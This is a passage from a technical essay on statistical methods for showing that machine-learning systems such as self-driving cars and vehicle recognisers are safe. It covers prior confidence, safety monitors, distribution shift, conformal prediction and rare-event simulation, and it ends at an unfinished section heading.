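One such modelling assumption is that the outcomes of successive demands are independent. Salako and Muhammad also consider a monitor whose chance of failing depends on whether it failed on the previous demand. If the assessor has any doubt about independence, a growing failure-free record at first raises worst-case confidence but eventually lowers it towards zero, because a very long run without failures may only mean that conditions stayed easy. According to *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated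 Tests* (2022), confidence can keep growing if the record includes some failures. This is presumably because scattered failures are evidence against one long spell of easy conditions.

### Where prior confidence could come from

The example with θ = 0.9 assumes 90% confidence that a car causes a death no more than once in nine billion miles. Studying a neural network could not justify that confidence, and *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* accepts that driving software built on machine learning cannot be expected to be free of faults. Zhao and colleagues instead seek this confidence from a separate safety monitor that takes over when the learned software fails, and may only need to bring the car to a safe stop. If the monitor contains no learned components, engineers can specify it fully and verify it by conventional methods.

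One proposal is to start with the fraction of similar earlier systems, verified by engineers in the same way, that turned out after long operation to have no safety faults. The assessor would lower that figure to allow for doubts about the data, and could raise it after failure-free simulation.

A simple monitor works best when danger is easy to detect. A safe stop is simple to specify, but the monitor must also detect when one is needed. If that requires recognising a pedestrian, the monitor faces the same perception problem as the system it checks. For the target recogniser, a simple monitor could block every target inside the mapped grounds of a hospital, but no simple rule can distinguish a farmer's truck from an identical one that a militia is using.

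Evidence about a monitor also depends on the network it watches because, as Zhao and colleagues point out, the monitor's chance of success depends on which errors the network makes. Suppose a network makes 100 dangerous errors in a million miles, and the monitor catches 99 of them. Retraining removes 60 errors that the monitor used to catch and introduces four that it misses. The network now makes only 44 errors, but the monitor misses five of them instead of one, so the car is more dangerous even though the monitor has not changed.

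The record of similar products is discouraging for perception networks on their own. Salako and Muhammad cite a comparison of 16 pedestrian detectors on six datasets that found persistent errors. They use such results to justify a nonzero lower bound on the failure probability, since no comparable detector has been perfect. The same results give no reason to believe that a new detector meets a very ambitious goal.

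### Judgement in numerical form

One objection is that θ is just an opinion expressed as a number. There is no record of a hundred similar cars, ninety of which later proved to kill less than once in nine billion miles. A company that wants a shorter test has an incentive to claim 0.9, and a regulator has no measurement to prove that the right figure is 0.5.

*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a system safety mailing list by one of Zhao's co-authors, addresses part of this. It argues that nobody would develop a vehicle without taking many precautions, so it is more realistic to ask what driving adds to the confidence those precautions already justify than to assume no prior knowledge. It also concedes that confidence after safe operation "depends heavily on what confidence you can have before it". Salako and Muhammad add that formal procedures exist for turning expert judgement into probabilities,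 and that American nuclear risk assessments have used them. These procedures are meant to make the judgement open and repeatable, but they do not reveal a true value of θ. Where several values are defensible, Salako and Muhammad recommend trying them all.

The reply is persuasive about the form of the prior, because an assessor can defend one number more easily than a full distribution. It doesn't establish where that number should come from. The method makes conservative assumptions about whatever the assessor doesn't specify, but it accepts θ as given, so an inflated θ produces an inflated conclusion. Zhao and colleagues write that more work is needed on how to justify sufficiently strong prior beliefs. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), which adopts the method for its model safety arguments, likewise says that the method could make the required testing feasible if confidence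 is already fairly high.

A sceptical regulator could still use the formula in reverse. If a company claims 95% confidence after 10 million death-free miles that its vehicles' death rate is no higher than that of human drivers, it must have been about 94.5% confident before the driving began. The regulator then knows that the driving added almost nothing and that the argument depends on the design evidence.

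### New software and new places

Developers keep updating their software and deploying it in new places, and counting from zero after each change discards a lot of evidence. Zhao and colleagues therefore extend the method to two unknown failure probabilities, one for the old version or city and one for the new. The assessor states θ for the old one and a confidence φ that the new one is no worse.

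The least favourable prior now has three parts. In one, with probability θ + φ − 1, both versions exactly meet the goal ε. In another, with probability 1 − θ, both are just worse than the claim p. In the last, with probability 1 − φ, the old version is almost perfect and the new one is just worse than p. If the old version has driven a miles without a death and the new one b miles, the posterior confidence in the new version is very nearly

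(θ + φ − 1)(1 − ε)^(a+b) / [(θ + φ − 1)(1 − ε)^(a+b) + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^(a+b) + (1 − φ)(1 − p)^b].

If θ + φ is 1 or less, the worst-case confidence is zero.

Suppose the assessor began with 90% confidence that the old version met the goal (θ = 0.9), and that version has just driven the 69 million miles it needed. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse (φ = 1), it needs no miles of its own. At φ = 0.99 it needs about 19 million, and at φ = 0.8 more than 170 million. The last figure is well above 69 million because the assessor believes only that the new version is probably no worse, which is weaker than 90% confidence that it meets the goal. At φ = 0.8, an assessor who can justify θ = 0.9 for the new version directly would do better to start again.

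Beyond a certain point, more death-free miles with the old version count against the new one. A very long death-free record makes it more likely that the old version was almost perfect, and in the least favourable prior, an almost perfect old version is paired with a new version that fails the claim. At φ = 0.99, a record of between about 93 million and 14 billion old miles is enough to support the claim without any new miles, but a longer record is not. This shows how little a statement about relative safety establishes when the assessor says nothing else about the new version.

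*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) adds a direct statement of confidence about the new conditions. In its example, a car moves from winter to summer driving in the same city. The assessor starts out 80% confident, for each season, that the car fails in at most one scenario in 10,000, and 90% confident that it fails no more often in summer than in winter. The claim being tested is that the car fails in at most one summer scenario in 1,000. After 200 failure-free summer scenarios, confidence in the claim is 84.4% without any winter evidence and about 89.9% with 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios. The winter scenarios have about the same effect as 120 summer ones, and the benefit levels off as more are added.

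The 90% is based on an illustrative drop in the share of adverse scenarios, from 14% in winter to 9% in summer. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues have not yet linked a measured comparison of conditions to the value of φ. A lower share of known hazards is also weak evidence if there is a hazard in summer that winter lacked, such as children on scooters. The paper covers only changes of environment and leaves software updates to future work. However, *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) had already dealt with cars that their makers believe they have improved.

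Some updates are repairs made after a failed test. Littlewood and Wright showed in 1997 that it is more cautious to keep the failure in the record and assume that the repair changed nothing than to restart the count of failure-free demands. Salako and Muhammad's 2025 paper gives figures from that work. Under a uniform prior, a program that needs 4,602 failure-free demands needs 9,229 in total if one of them fails. If the failure came on demand 3,000, restarting the count would require only 7,602 in total. Neither approach covers a repair that makes the program worse.

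Developers can also use evidence from earlier operation by expanding in stages. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) proposes starting with a small deployment of self-driving cars and using its safe operation to justify a larger one. At each stage the developer has to show only that an accident is unlikely over a limited period ahead, which takes far less evidence than bounding the long-run death rate. The first stage still depends on confidence gained before the cars were on the road.

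### Falling takeover rates

Companies that test driverless cars on public roads usually have to put a safety driver in the car, and the authorities require them to report how often the driver takes over. Takeovers are far more common than crashes. Their rate per mile has tended to fall as the technology matures, but this decline does not necessarily mean that the cars are becoming safer.

Zhao and colleagues had earlier fitted statistical models to 51 months of takeover data from the robotaxi company Waymo, and found them useful for predicting future takeovers. They recommend using such forecasts to plan road tests, but not to decide whether a car is safe. A takeover depends on the driver as well as the car. Nervous drivers intervene when nothing is wrong, and some dangerous moments go unnoticed because no other vehicle was nearby. As the software improves, drivers may also trust it more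 and pay less attention, so the takeover rate falls partly because they miss dangers they would once have caught. If regulators or investors reward a low rate, companies also have an incentive to reduce takeovers without reducing danger.

Even if every takeover marked a real hazard, extrapolating the trend could still mislead, because the rate can fall over four years even though some updates in that period made the car worse. Safety depends on the version now on the road, and the latest update may have broken the trend. The model will keep predicting improvement until new failures show otherwise.

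Zhao and colleagues accept trends as a legitimate source of prior confidence. To use them this way, the developer would first have to remove unnecessary takeovers from the log and add the dangerous moments that nobody noticed. The developer would also have to show that the model's past predictions at 99% confidence were right about 99% of the time. Researchers have rarely checked such models at that confidence level.

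## What a test result is worth after conditions change

An assessor can carry some evidence over to new conditions by stating a belief that they are no worse than the old ones, as in the move from winter to summer driving. A more direct approach is to describe how the new operating distribution differs from the old one and calculate how much the failure probability could rise. Whether this works depends on the kind of shift.

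### Four kinds of change

Known conditions can become more or less common. A recogniser tested where ambulances are rare may be used in a besieged town where they are common. Statisticians distinguish two kinds of shift. Under covariate shift, some kinds of image become more common, but the right answer for any given image stays the same. Under label shift, the share of each class changes, but each class looks the same as before. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) give a medical example of label shift in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*. During an epidemic, pneumonia becomes more common but produces the same symptoms. A cough is then more likely to mean pneumonia, so an analyst who assumes covariate shift will get the wrong answer.

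Images of vehicles can also change while the correct label for each one stays the same, for example when an army repaints its trucks or a drone gets a new camera.

The correct label for the same image can change over time, which machine learning researchers call concept shift. For example, if a militia starts to use a common white pickup, a picture that could only have shown a civilian vehicle last year may now show a military one.

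Finally, the system can encounter a kind of object that was never in the test, such as an inflatable tank. In real deployments, all four changes often occur together.

### Reweighting results by condition

Changed frequencies are the easiest to correct. A tester who recorded the results separately for each condition, and who knows the new frequencies, multiplies each condition's failure rate by its new share and adds up the products. In this invented example, the recogniser made 28 errors in 100,000 encounters:

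| Condition | Errors in the test | Share of test | Share in new region | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 9 in 90,000 | 90% | 50% | 0.56 |
| Dust | 9 in 9,000 | 9% | 20% | 2.2 |
| Night | 10 in 1,000 | 1% | 30% | 30 |

The tested error rate is 2.8 in 10,000. With the same recogniser, the rate in the new region is 0.5 × 0.0001 + 0.2 × 0.001 + 0.3 × 0.01, or about 32 in 10,000. The calculation assumes that night encounters there are as difficult as those in the test.

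The weight is the new share divided by the old one. Large weights make the result less certain, because a few test encounters then stand for a large part of the new operation. Here almost the whole estimate depends on the ten errors at night. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, give a popular rule of thumb for the effective sample size, where wᵢ is the weight of encounter i:

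n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ².

For the table it gives about 10,300, so the 100,000 encounters are worth roughly a tenth of their number.

For rare failures the rule can be far too optimistic. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) considers a subgroup that makes up 0.05% of the old data and about 1% of the new, so its weight is about 21. Suppose the subgroup is ambulances and the recogniser made no errors in 30,000 test encounters. The rule of thumb reduces the sample only to about 25,000, which would leave the ceiling on the error rate near one in 10,000. But the test included only about 15 ambulances. Fifteen successes cannot rule out an error rate of up to 18% on ambulances, which alone could produce about 20 errors in 10,000 encounters in the new region. The rule describes how much a weighted average varies, and ambulances hardly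 affect that average unless the recogniser fails on them.

Reweighting is most trustworthy when the testers caused the difference between the test data and the new setting, for example by filming too many night encounters. *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) notes that the assumptions reweighting needs are known to hold in such cases, because the world has not changed between the two samples. In other cases, testers need labels from the new setting to verify those assumptions.

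### What unlabelled field data can settle

A system in the field collects plenty of images, but usually nobody labels them. Lipton and colleagues show how to estimate the new class frequencies from such unlabeled data under label shift. Their method needs only how often the classifier confused each class with each of the others in the original test, and how often it predicts each class in the field.

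Suppose a recogniser flags 90% of military vehicles and 1% of civilian ones. In the test, 1% of vehicles were military, so it flagged 1.9% of all vehicles. In a new region it flags 5.45%. If m is the new military share, then

0.90m + 0.01(1 − m) = 0.0545,

which gives m = 5%. About 17% of the flagged vehicles are then civilian, compared with 52% in the test, so a flag has become more reliable.

The method works only if each class looks as it did before, every class in the field was in the original data, and the classifier's outputs differ enough between classes for the equations to have a single solution. A tester can check the last condition in advance, but needs labels to check whether the classes still look the same.

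If that premise is false, the conclusion can be badly wrong. Suppose the military share is still 1%, but civilians in the new region drive surplus army trucks. The recogniser could again flag 5.45% of vehicles, but 83% of those flagged would be civilian. The flag rate is the same in both cases, but someone who checked twenty of the flagged vehicles could easily tell which case applied.

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that old labelled data and new unlabelled data determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new data only if an assumption about the shift fixes the correct labels for that data. An analyst who knows only that the shift is either covariate shift or label shift can still get two different error rates from the same data, depending on which they assume.

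Garg and colleagues also offer a practical way to estimate a classifier's error rate in the field. They choose a confidence threshold so that the share of test images below it equals the classifier's error rate on the test. The share of field images below the same threshold is then the estimate. Across many image and text datasets, the method's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. They state that the method must fail on some shifts. It would also give little warning of rare dangerous errors, since it counts a confident mistake about a decoy as a correct answer.

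Unlabelled data cannot correct for concept shift. *Beyond Discrepancy* (2024) gives an example in which the old and new distributions differ only in how the objects should be labelled, so no amount of unlabelled data helps. When objects change in appearance or new ones appear, unlabelled images can show that something unfamiliar has arrived, which is useful for monitoring in service, but not how often the recogniser gets it right.

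### Worst-case bounds

Often an analyst knows only that the new distribution is within a given statistical distance of the old one. A worst-case bound then gives the highest failure probability that any distribution within that distance could produce.

Let P be the distribution of demands in testing and Q the distribution after conditions change. Each demand consists of an image and its correct answer. F is the set of demands on which the system fails, and p = P(F) is the failure probability under P. Suppose p is 10⁻⁶. Showing with 95% confidence that p is no higher than this would require about three million independent demands without a failure. The density ratio v is how many times as often a given demand occurs under Q as under P.

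**Total variation distance.** This is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to any one set of demands. F is such a set, so with a distance of d,

Q(F) ≤ p + d.

If the distance is 0.01, the failure probability can be as high as about 0.01, because in the worst case 1% of all demands move from inputs the system handles to inputs on which it fails.

**Chi-squared divergence.** This is the average of (v − 1)² under P, written χ². Let f equal 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Then Q(F) − p is the average of (v − 1)(f − p) under P, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the average of a product to the square root of the product of the average squares. The average of (f − p)² is p(1 − p), so

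Q(F) ≤ p + √(χ² p(1 − p)).

With χ² = 1, this is about 10⁻³. The divergence can be that small even if the failing inputs become a thousand times more common, because they were originally so rare that they contribute little to the average.

**A cap on the density ratio.** Suppose no demand becomes more than B times as common, so that v ≤ B everywhere. Q(F) is the average of v × f under P, and therefore

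Q(F) ≤ Bp.

A cap of 10 allows 10⁻⁵.

| Known limit on the change | New ceiling if p = 10⁻⁶ | New ceiling if p = 10⁻⁹ | Limit needed to keep 10⁻⁶ from exceeding 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance of 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.000009 |
| Chi-squared divergence of 1 | 0.001 | 0.00003 | 0.00008 |
| Density ratio of at most 10 | 0.00001 | 0.00000001 | 10 |

Only the cap keeps the claim useful, because it multiplies the tested rate. The total variation bound adds a fixed amount that no further testing of the old conditions can reduce. The chi-squared bound shrinks only with the square root of the tested rate, so a rate a thousand times lower gives a ceiling only about 30 times lower. An analyst who tried to establish a much smaller distance instead would have to examine more than 300,000 encounters from the new setting to rule out, with 95% confidence, a new hazard that appears in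 nine of every million.

The cap is also the hardest limit to justify. Analysts can count how much more common night driving has become, but the bound holds only if the cap applies to every demand, including rare ones on which the system fails. Pournaderi warns that the largest ratio observed in a sample does not certify the maximum. If a kind of object that never occurred under P now appears, its old frequency is zero, so its density ratio and the chi-squared divergence are both infinite. A cap of 10 therefore assumes that no new kind of object has appeared. The total variation distance remains finite when one does, but it gives a weak ceiling.

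Distributionally robust certificates apply the same reasoning to trained networks. In *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, Weber, Li and colleagues (2022) bound the average loss under every distribution within a stated Hellinger distance of the tested one. Hellinger distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. The method needs the mean and variance of the test loss, with an allowance for sampling error, but no access to the network's inner workings. It also requires that the loss have a known maximum and that somebody supply the distance, which must not be too large.

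Such a certificate can be informative about ordinary accuracy. At a distance of 0.1, the formula of Weber and colleagues turns a tested error rate of 5% into a ceiling of about 13%. It turns a tested rate of 10⁻⁶ into a ceiling of about 2%, some 20,000 times the tested rate. Both ceilings are mathematically sound, but the second no longer supports an error rate anywhere near the one measured in the test.

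### Objects that were not in the test

Suppose an army starts to put out inflatable tanks. The recogniser meets one in every 1,000 encounters and reports it as a real tank half the time. Its failure rate is now

0.001 × 0.5 + 0.999 × 10⁻⁶ ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁴,

or 500 times the tested rate. Nearly all the failures involve decoys, so better performance on everything else would make no visible difference. To bring the decoys' contribution down to one failure in a million encounters, the recogniser would have to fail on no more than one decoy in 1,000. Testers who had the decoy could check this with about 3,000 failure-free encounters, but they first have to know that it exists. An opponent who saw the decoys work would also put out more of them.

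Testers can at least estimate how much of the old operating distribution their sample missed. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, takes the number of kinds that appeared exactly once, f₁, and divides it by the number of observations:

unseen share ≈ f₁ / n.

We can see why by removing one encounter at random from the sample. The remaining encounters lack its kind only if that kind appeared once in the sample, which has probability f₁/n. If 30,000 encounters include 60 kinds of vehicle that appeared once each, about 0.2% of future encounters will involve a kind that the test did not contain.

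If conditions stay the same and the recogniser made no errors in that test, the ceiling of one error in 10,000 already covers these unseen kinds. If frequencies change, any of these kinds could become common, and the tester cannot correct for that by reweighting because the test has no results for them.

The estimate depends on what counts as a kind. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) extends the idea to kinds that appeared fewer than some minimum number of times. One of its datasets came from motion sensors worn by two people. Sorting the data by activity alone gave 14 kinds. Adding the sensor's tilt raised the number to 44, and adding the intensity of movement raised it to 78. The share of the data in poorly covered kinds grew each time. With a still finer division, about 95% of the data fell into kinds with fewer than five examples. The figure was also about 95% for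 a dataset of 275 hospital admissions, which Pal and colleagues present as evidence that the problem is general. The match may have more to do with the small samples and fine categories, since almost any dataset looks sparse when divided finely enough.

Good–Turing also assumes independent observations. If a tester counts video frames, a vehicle encountered only once may appear in a hundred frames, so f₁ falls to almost zero and the estimate wrongly implies that the test missed nothing. Counting encounters instead of frames avoids this error. The estimate also doesn't account for objects that arrived after the test, such as the inflatable tank, which was absent from the distribution the test sampled.

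### Many hazards that are each very rare

Rare hazards can cause a programme of testing and repair to fail even when there is no opponent and the world does not change. Koopman (2018), a self-driving car safety engineer, compares two imaginary worlds in which a car meets a dangerous surprise once every million miles on average. One world has 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once every 100 million miles, and the other has 100,000 kinds, each occurring once every 100 billion miles.

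In the world with 100 kinds of surprise, the car has met each kind about ten times after a billion miles of testing, and with luck the engineers have fixed them all. In the world with 100,000 kinds, the car has also met about 1,000 surprises, but they cover only about 1% of the kinds. If the engineers fix every one of those, the average distance between surprises rises from 1 million miles to only 1.01 million.

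The Good–Turing estimate can distinguish the two worlds. It divides the number of kinds of surprise seen exactly once by the miles driven. With 100 kinds, hardly any would have appeared only once after a billion miles. With 100,000, about 990 would have, which gives one surprise of an unseen kind every 1.01 million miles, exactly the rate that remains after the repairs. A company that logs its surprises can therefore check whether most of them are still of kinds it hasn't seen before.

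Nobody has shown that real roads resemble the world with 100,000 kinds. Koopman put a question mark after "heavy tail distribution", the statistical term for such a pattern. His blog post *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) says only that a heavy tail could make it impossible to rely on driving the car and fixing failures as they occur. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) similarly argues that if the tail is heavy, finding enough of the unknown hazards may be economically infeasible, even for a car that handles all the known ones.

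The arithmetic also assumes that each repair removes one kind of surprise. A network trained on one person in an unusual costume may do better with other costumes, in which case 1,000 repairs could remove far more than 1,000 kinds. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman doubts this, arguing that many hazards are new combinations of ordinary things. A pedestrian resting a hand on a fixed stop sign looks much like a construction worker holding a portable one, but a car should stop and then drive on in the first case and must stay stopped in the second. He adds that retraining can fail even for a known problem, citing a March 2026 news report about a school district that tried without success to help Waymo's cars learn to stop for school buses. The best evidence of how far repairs generalise is the rate of new surprises after each update.

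### Weighted conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a set of possible answers and guarantees that it contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%, without relying on the network's own confidence. The analyst takes labelled examples that the network did not train on, scores how badly its output fits the right answer for each, and finds a threshold that about 90% of the scores do not exceed. For a new image, the set includes every answer whose score is no higher than the threshold. The guarantee holds for any network, but only if the new image comes from the same distribution as the labelled examples.

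Tibshirani and colleagues extend the method to covariate shift by giving each labelled example a weight equal to its density ratio. If the new setting has three times as many images of some kind, the scores of those images count three times as much when the analyst sets the threshold. The new image also gets a weight, and the method treats its unknown score as infinitely bad to guard against setting the threshold too low.

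Researchers tested weighted conformal prediction on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by aerofoils, selecting new test points so that some conditions became more common. Ordinary conformal intervals, set to contain the true value 90% of the time, did so only 82.2% of the time. This rose to 90.8% with the correct weights and 91.0% with weights estimated from unlabelled data. One of the two estimation methods produced infinite weights in about 2% of cases until the researchers limited its output.

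The guarantee requires the right answer for a given input to stay the same, every new kind of input to have been possible in the old setting, and the density ratio to be known. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes a corresponding guarantee for label shift. According to *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025), coverage is exact with the correct weights and approximate when the weights are nearly correct. Approximate coverage can't support a claim of one failure in a million unless somebody can bound the error at that scale.

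Very low error rates also require a lot of data. To permit only one wrong set in a million, the unweighted method needs at least 999,999 labelled examples. With fewer, the threshold is infinite and the set contains every possible answer. A recogniser would then always reply "civilian or military", which is never wrong but doesn't help to tell the two apart. For an image of a kind that has become ten times as common, the requirement rises to about ten million examples.

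The 90% coverage is an average over all the sets of labelled examples the analyst might have collected. Pournaderi points out that, with a large sample and no shift, the threshold an analyst gets from one such set gives too little coverage about half the time. His correction uses a slightly stricter threshold, so that the coverage is adequate with a stated confidence.

Pournaderi also finds that a shift can reduce the effective sample by less than the largest weight suggests. In his example with a weight of 21 and a permitted error of 5%, the shift reduces the effective sample by a factor of about five, because the subgroup makes up only 1% of the new population and cannot account for all the permitted errors. This advantage disappears when the permitted error is very small. At 0.01%, the subgroup's share of the population is a hundred times the permitted error, so the subgroup could account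 for all the permitted errors, and the same formula reduces the sample by the full factor of 21.

### When a system changes its own conditions

A system can itself cause the distribution shift. If a recogniser's output determines where a drone flies next, it also influences what the drone will film, so its makers cannot know the new distribution until they deploy it. *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (Manoharan, July 2026) measures the effect of such feedback in a simulated power grid, examining what happens to a safety certificate when a new controller starts to run the grid.

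Grid operators regularly check whether losing any one power line would overload another. A full calculation for every line takes too long, so they score each outage with a fast approximation and skip those that look safe. Manoharan used data from the old way of running the grid to set the threshold for skipping, so that at most 15% of the skipped outages would cause an overload. A new controller then minimised generating costs and ignored possible outages. On a standard 300-node test grid, it raised the share of outages that would cause an overload from 30% to 61%.

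The fixed certificate then slightly exceeded its budget, as 16.6% of the skipped outages would have caused an overload. The controller was a conventional cost optimiser, not a learned system, and Manoharan leaves learned controllers to future work. Failure rates were much higher on two other test grids, between 50% and 86%, but mainly because the load was raised artificially. On the larger of those grids, every outage in one group caused an overload, yet the fast approximation predicted no overload for 97% of them. No threshold on its score could have separated that 97% from safe outages.

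Weighted conformal prediction needs the density ratio between the old and new conditions, which nobody knows when the controller is creating the new ones, so it would not have solved this. Manoharan instead draws a random sample of outages from the current conditions in each control period, runs the full calculation on them, and resets the threshold using an exact binomial bound. Under the new controller, this kept the overload rate among unchecked outages to 4.3%, but it required running the full calculation on 84% of outages, compared with 54% for the fixed certificate.

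The audit works under any shift because it replaces the old test with a new one. This takes little work, for two reasons that rarely apply to perception. First, the operator can get the right answer at any time by running the full calculation, whereas somebody has to find out what a vehicle in a drone image really was. Second, the permitted error rate is high. Fifteen audited outages with no overloads support a limit of 15% at 90% confidence. At the same confidence, a limit of one error in 10,000 would need about 23,000 labelled encounters with no errors, in every period for which the recogniser's owner wants a fresh guarantee.

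## Simulation that makes failures more frequent

A simulator records what it draws, so testers have the correct label for every image without the expense of labelling real encounters. They can also run it on many computers at once without endangering anyone. But if the simulator reproduces ordinary traffic faithfully, failures are as rare in it as on the road.

### The cost of plain simulation

In plain simulation, also called Monte Carlo simulation, the tester draws N scenarios from the operating distribution and estimates the failure probability p by dividing the number of failures by N. The expected number of failures is Np, with a standard deviation of about √(Np). The relative standard error is about 1/√(Np), so reducing it to 10% takes about 100 failures. If p is one in a million, that means 100 million runs, which would take one computer about 190 years at a minute per run.

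By the rule of three, about three million failure-free runs would be enough to put a 95% upper confidence bound of one in a million on the failure rate, but not to estimate the rate itself.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling means testing rare conditions more often than they occur and correcting the result by weights. Let P(x) be the probability of scenario x in ordinary operation, Q(x) its probability in the test, and f(x) equal 1 if the system fails in that scenario and 0 if it does not. Then

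p = Σ P(x) f(x) = Σ Q(x) [P(x)/Q(x)] f(x).

The second sum is an average over test scenarios in which each failure counts with the weight w(x) = P(x)/Q(x). The tester can therefore draw N scenarios from Q, add up the weights of those in which the system fails, and divide by N. On average this gives exactly p, as long as Q can produce every scenario in which the system can fail. Reweighting real test data used the same ratio, but here the tester chooses Q and therefore knows the weights if P is also known.

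Suppose fog occurs on one approach to a pedestrian in 1,000, and a detector misses the pedestrian on one foggy approach in 1,000 and never in clear weather. Its failure probability is one in a million. The tester makes half of the simulated approaches foggy:

| Weather | Share in operation | Share of test | Weight | Runs | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 0.1% | 50% | 0.002 | 100,000 | 100 |
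| Clear | 99.9% | 50% | 1.998 | 100,000 | 0 |

The estimate is 100 × 0.002 / 200,000, or one in a million. Its standard error is about 10% of the estimate. Without making failures more frequent, the same precision would take 100 million runs instead of 200,000.

This worked because every failure had a small weight. A single failure in clear weather would have added 1.998/200,000, about ten in a million, and raised the estimate elevenfold. If the detector failed on one clear approach in 100,000, there would be a 37% chance that it failed in none of the 100,000 clear runs, and the tester would then report a rate eleven times too low. Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021) warn in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* that producing more failures does not by itself make an estimate better than plain simulation.

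An ideal test would draw only failures, each in proportion to how often it occurs in operation. Every weight would then equal p, so a single run would give the exact answer. Nobody can build this test without already knowing p, but there are several methods for approximating the test.

### The cross-entropy method

In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) tested two driving programs on a simulated stretch of the I-80 highway in California. One program relied mainly on lidar, which measures distances with laser light, and the other also used rendered camera images. The tested car shared about two kilometres of road with five cars controlled by neural networks trained on recordings of real traffic. A run counted as dangerous if the time left before a collision fell below a set threshold.

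The researchers used the cross-entropy method to find a good test distribution:

1. Choose a family of distributions with adjustable settings, such as the other cars' typical speeds and positions, and start from ordinary traffic.
2. Run a few thousand scenarios and record how close each came to a collision.
3. Select the most dangerous 1%, even if none of them crosses the threshold yet.
4. Change the settings to make such scenarios more likely, weighting each one by how common it is in ordinary traffic.
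5. Repeat until dangerous runs are common, then draw a new sample and calculate the weighted estimate.

The resulting traffic boxed in the tested car, and cars behind it drove 20% faster. This traffic produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as plain simulation.

For the lidar program, O'Kelly and colleagues checked the estimates against 1.3 million plain runs. At the strictest threshold, the plain runs gave 12.4 dangerous events per million, with a standard error of 3.1. The weighted estimate from 100,000 runs was 19.8 per million, with a standard error of 8.9, compared with a standard error of 14.1 for the same number of plain runs. This comparison does not count the 500,000 runs used for the search.

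The two estimates agreed less well elsewhere. At one looser threshold, the weighted estimate was 1,080 per million and the plain one 1,330, a gap of about 2.5 standard errors. For the camera program, the weighted estimate was lower at all four thresholds, and less than half the plain one at one of them. These four comparisons reuse the same runs, so they are not independent evidence, and the plain estimates were imprecise. But the weighted estimates would tend to be too low if the search had missed some dangerous scenarios.

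*Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha, 2019) later applied adaptive importance sampling to Comma AI's OpenPilot, a complete commercial system.

### Splitting and neural bridge sampling

Splitting, also called subset simulation, reaches a rare failure through a series of less rare steps. The tester runs a set of ordinary scenarios, keeps the 10% that came closest to failure, and copies them until the set is full again. The tester then makes small random changes to each copy, rejecting any change that takes it back below the level of danger already reached. The changes must also keep scenarios above that level as common relative to one another as they are in ordinary operation. The tester repeats these steps until many scenarios fail.

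If each step keeps one scenario in ten and those kept at the sixth step are all failures, the failure probability is (1/10)⁶, or one in a million. If the scenarios at every step were independent, a standard error of 10% would take 5,400 scenarios per step, or about 32,000 runs in all. The actual number is higher because copies start out identical, and making them differ takes many changes, each requiring a new run.

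Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, replace the fixed levels with a gradual shift towards failure. Let d(x) be how far scenario x is from failing, with d = 0 for a failure. At stage k, each scenario has the relative frequency

g_k(x) = P(x) exp(−β_k d(x)).

When β = 0, the distribution is that of ordinary traffic, and as β grows, the scenarios that don't fail gradually disappear. At each stage the algorithm raises β by an amount that keeps the new distribution close to the previous one. It copies scenarios according to their new frequencies and moves the copies, using the slope of d to find failures faster. It also trains a neural network to map each stage's scenarios onto a standard bell curve, which makes successive stages easier to compare.

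To find how much total probability remains from one stage to the next, the method compares both with a "bridge" distribution between them:

ratio = (average of √(g_k/g_{k−1}) over the old stage) / (average of √(g_{k−1}/g_k) over the new stage).

Multiplying all these ratios together, and then by the share of failures in the last stage, gives p.

Sinha and colleagues gave each method the same number of runs on a given problem, between 50,000 and 100,000, and repeated each experiment ten times. The table gives the typical error as a percentage of the true failure rate. For the two racing programs, this error includes only the variation between repetitions, because even two million plain runs were too few to estimate the true rate precisely.

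| System | Approximate failure rate | Plain simulation | Splitting | Neural bridge sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car climbing out of a valley | 16 per million | 49% | 74% | 31% |
| Rocket landing in wind | 23 per million | 105% | 18% | 10% |
| Racing program A | 25 per million | 104% | 101% | 48% |
| Racing program B | 9.5 per million | 98% | 90% | 35% |

Splitting worked well for the rocket but was worse than plain simulation for the car in the valley. The car's failures form a thin, curved region, and the copied scenarios did not spread through it properly. Other researchers had formally verified the car's neural network controller, but only for starts from rest. The failures appeared when Sinha and colleagues added a tiny random starting speed.

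The racing programs are the closest of these examples to a perception system because they steer from images. Their average scores were nearly equal (903 and 899), but one failed more than twice as often as the other. For the most extreme failures, plain simulation with the same budget could not distinguish them.

### Surrounding traffic that learns to cause crashes

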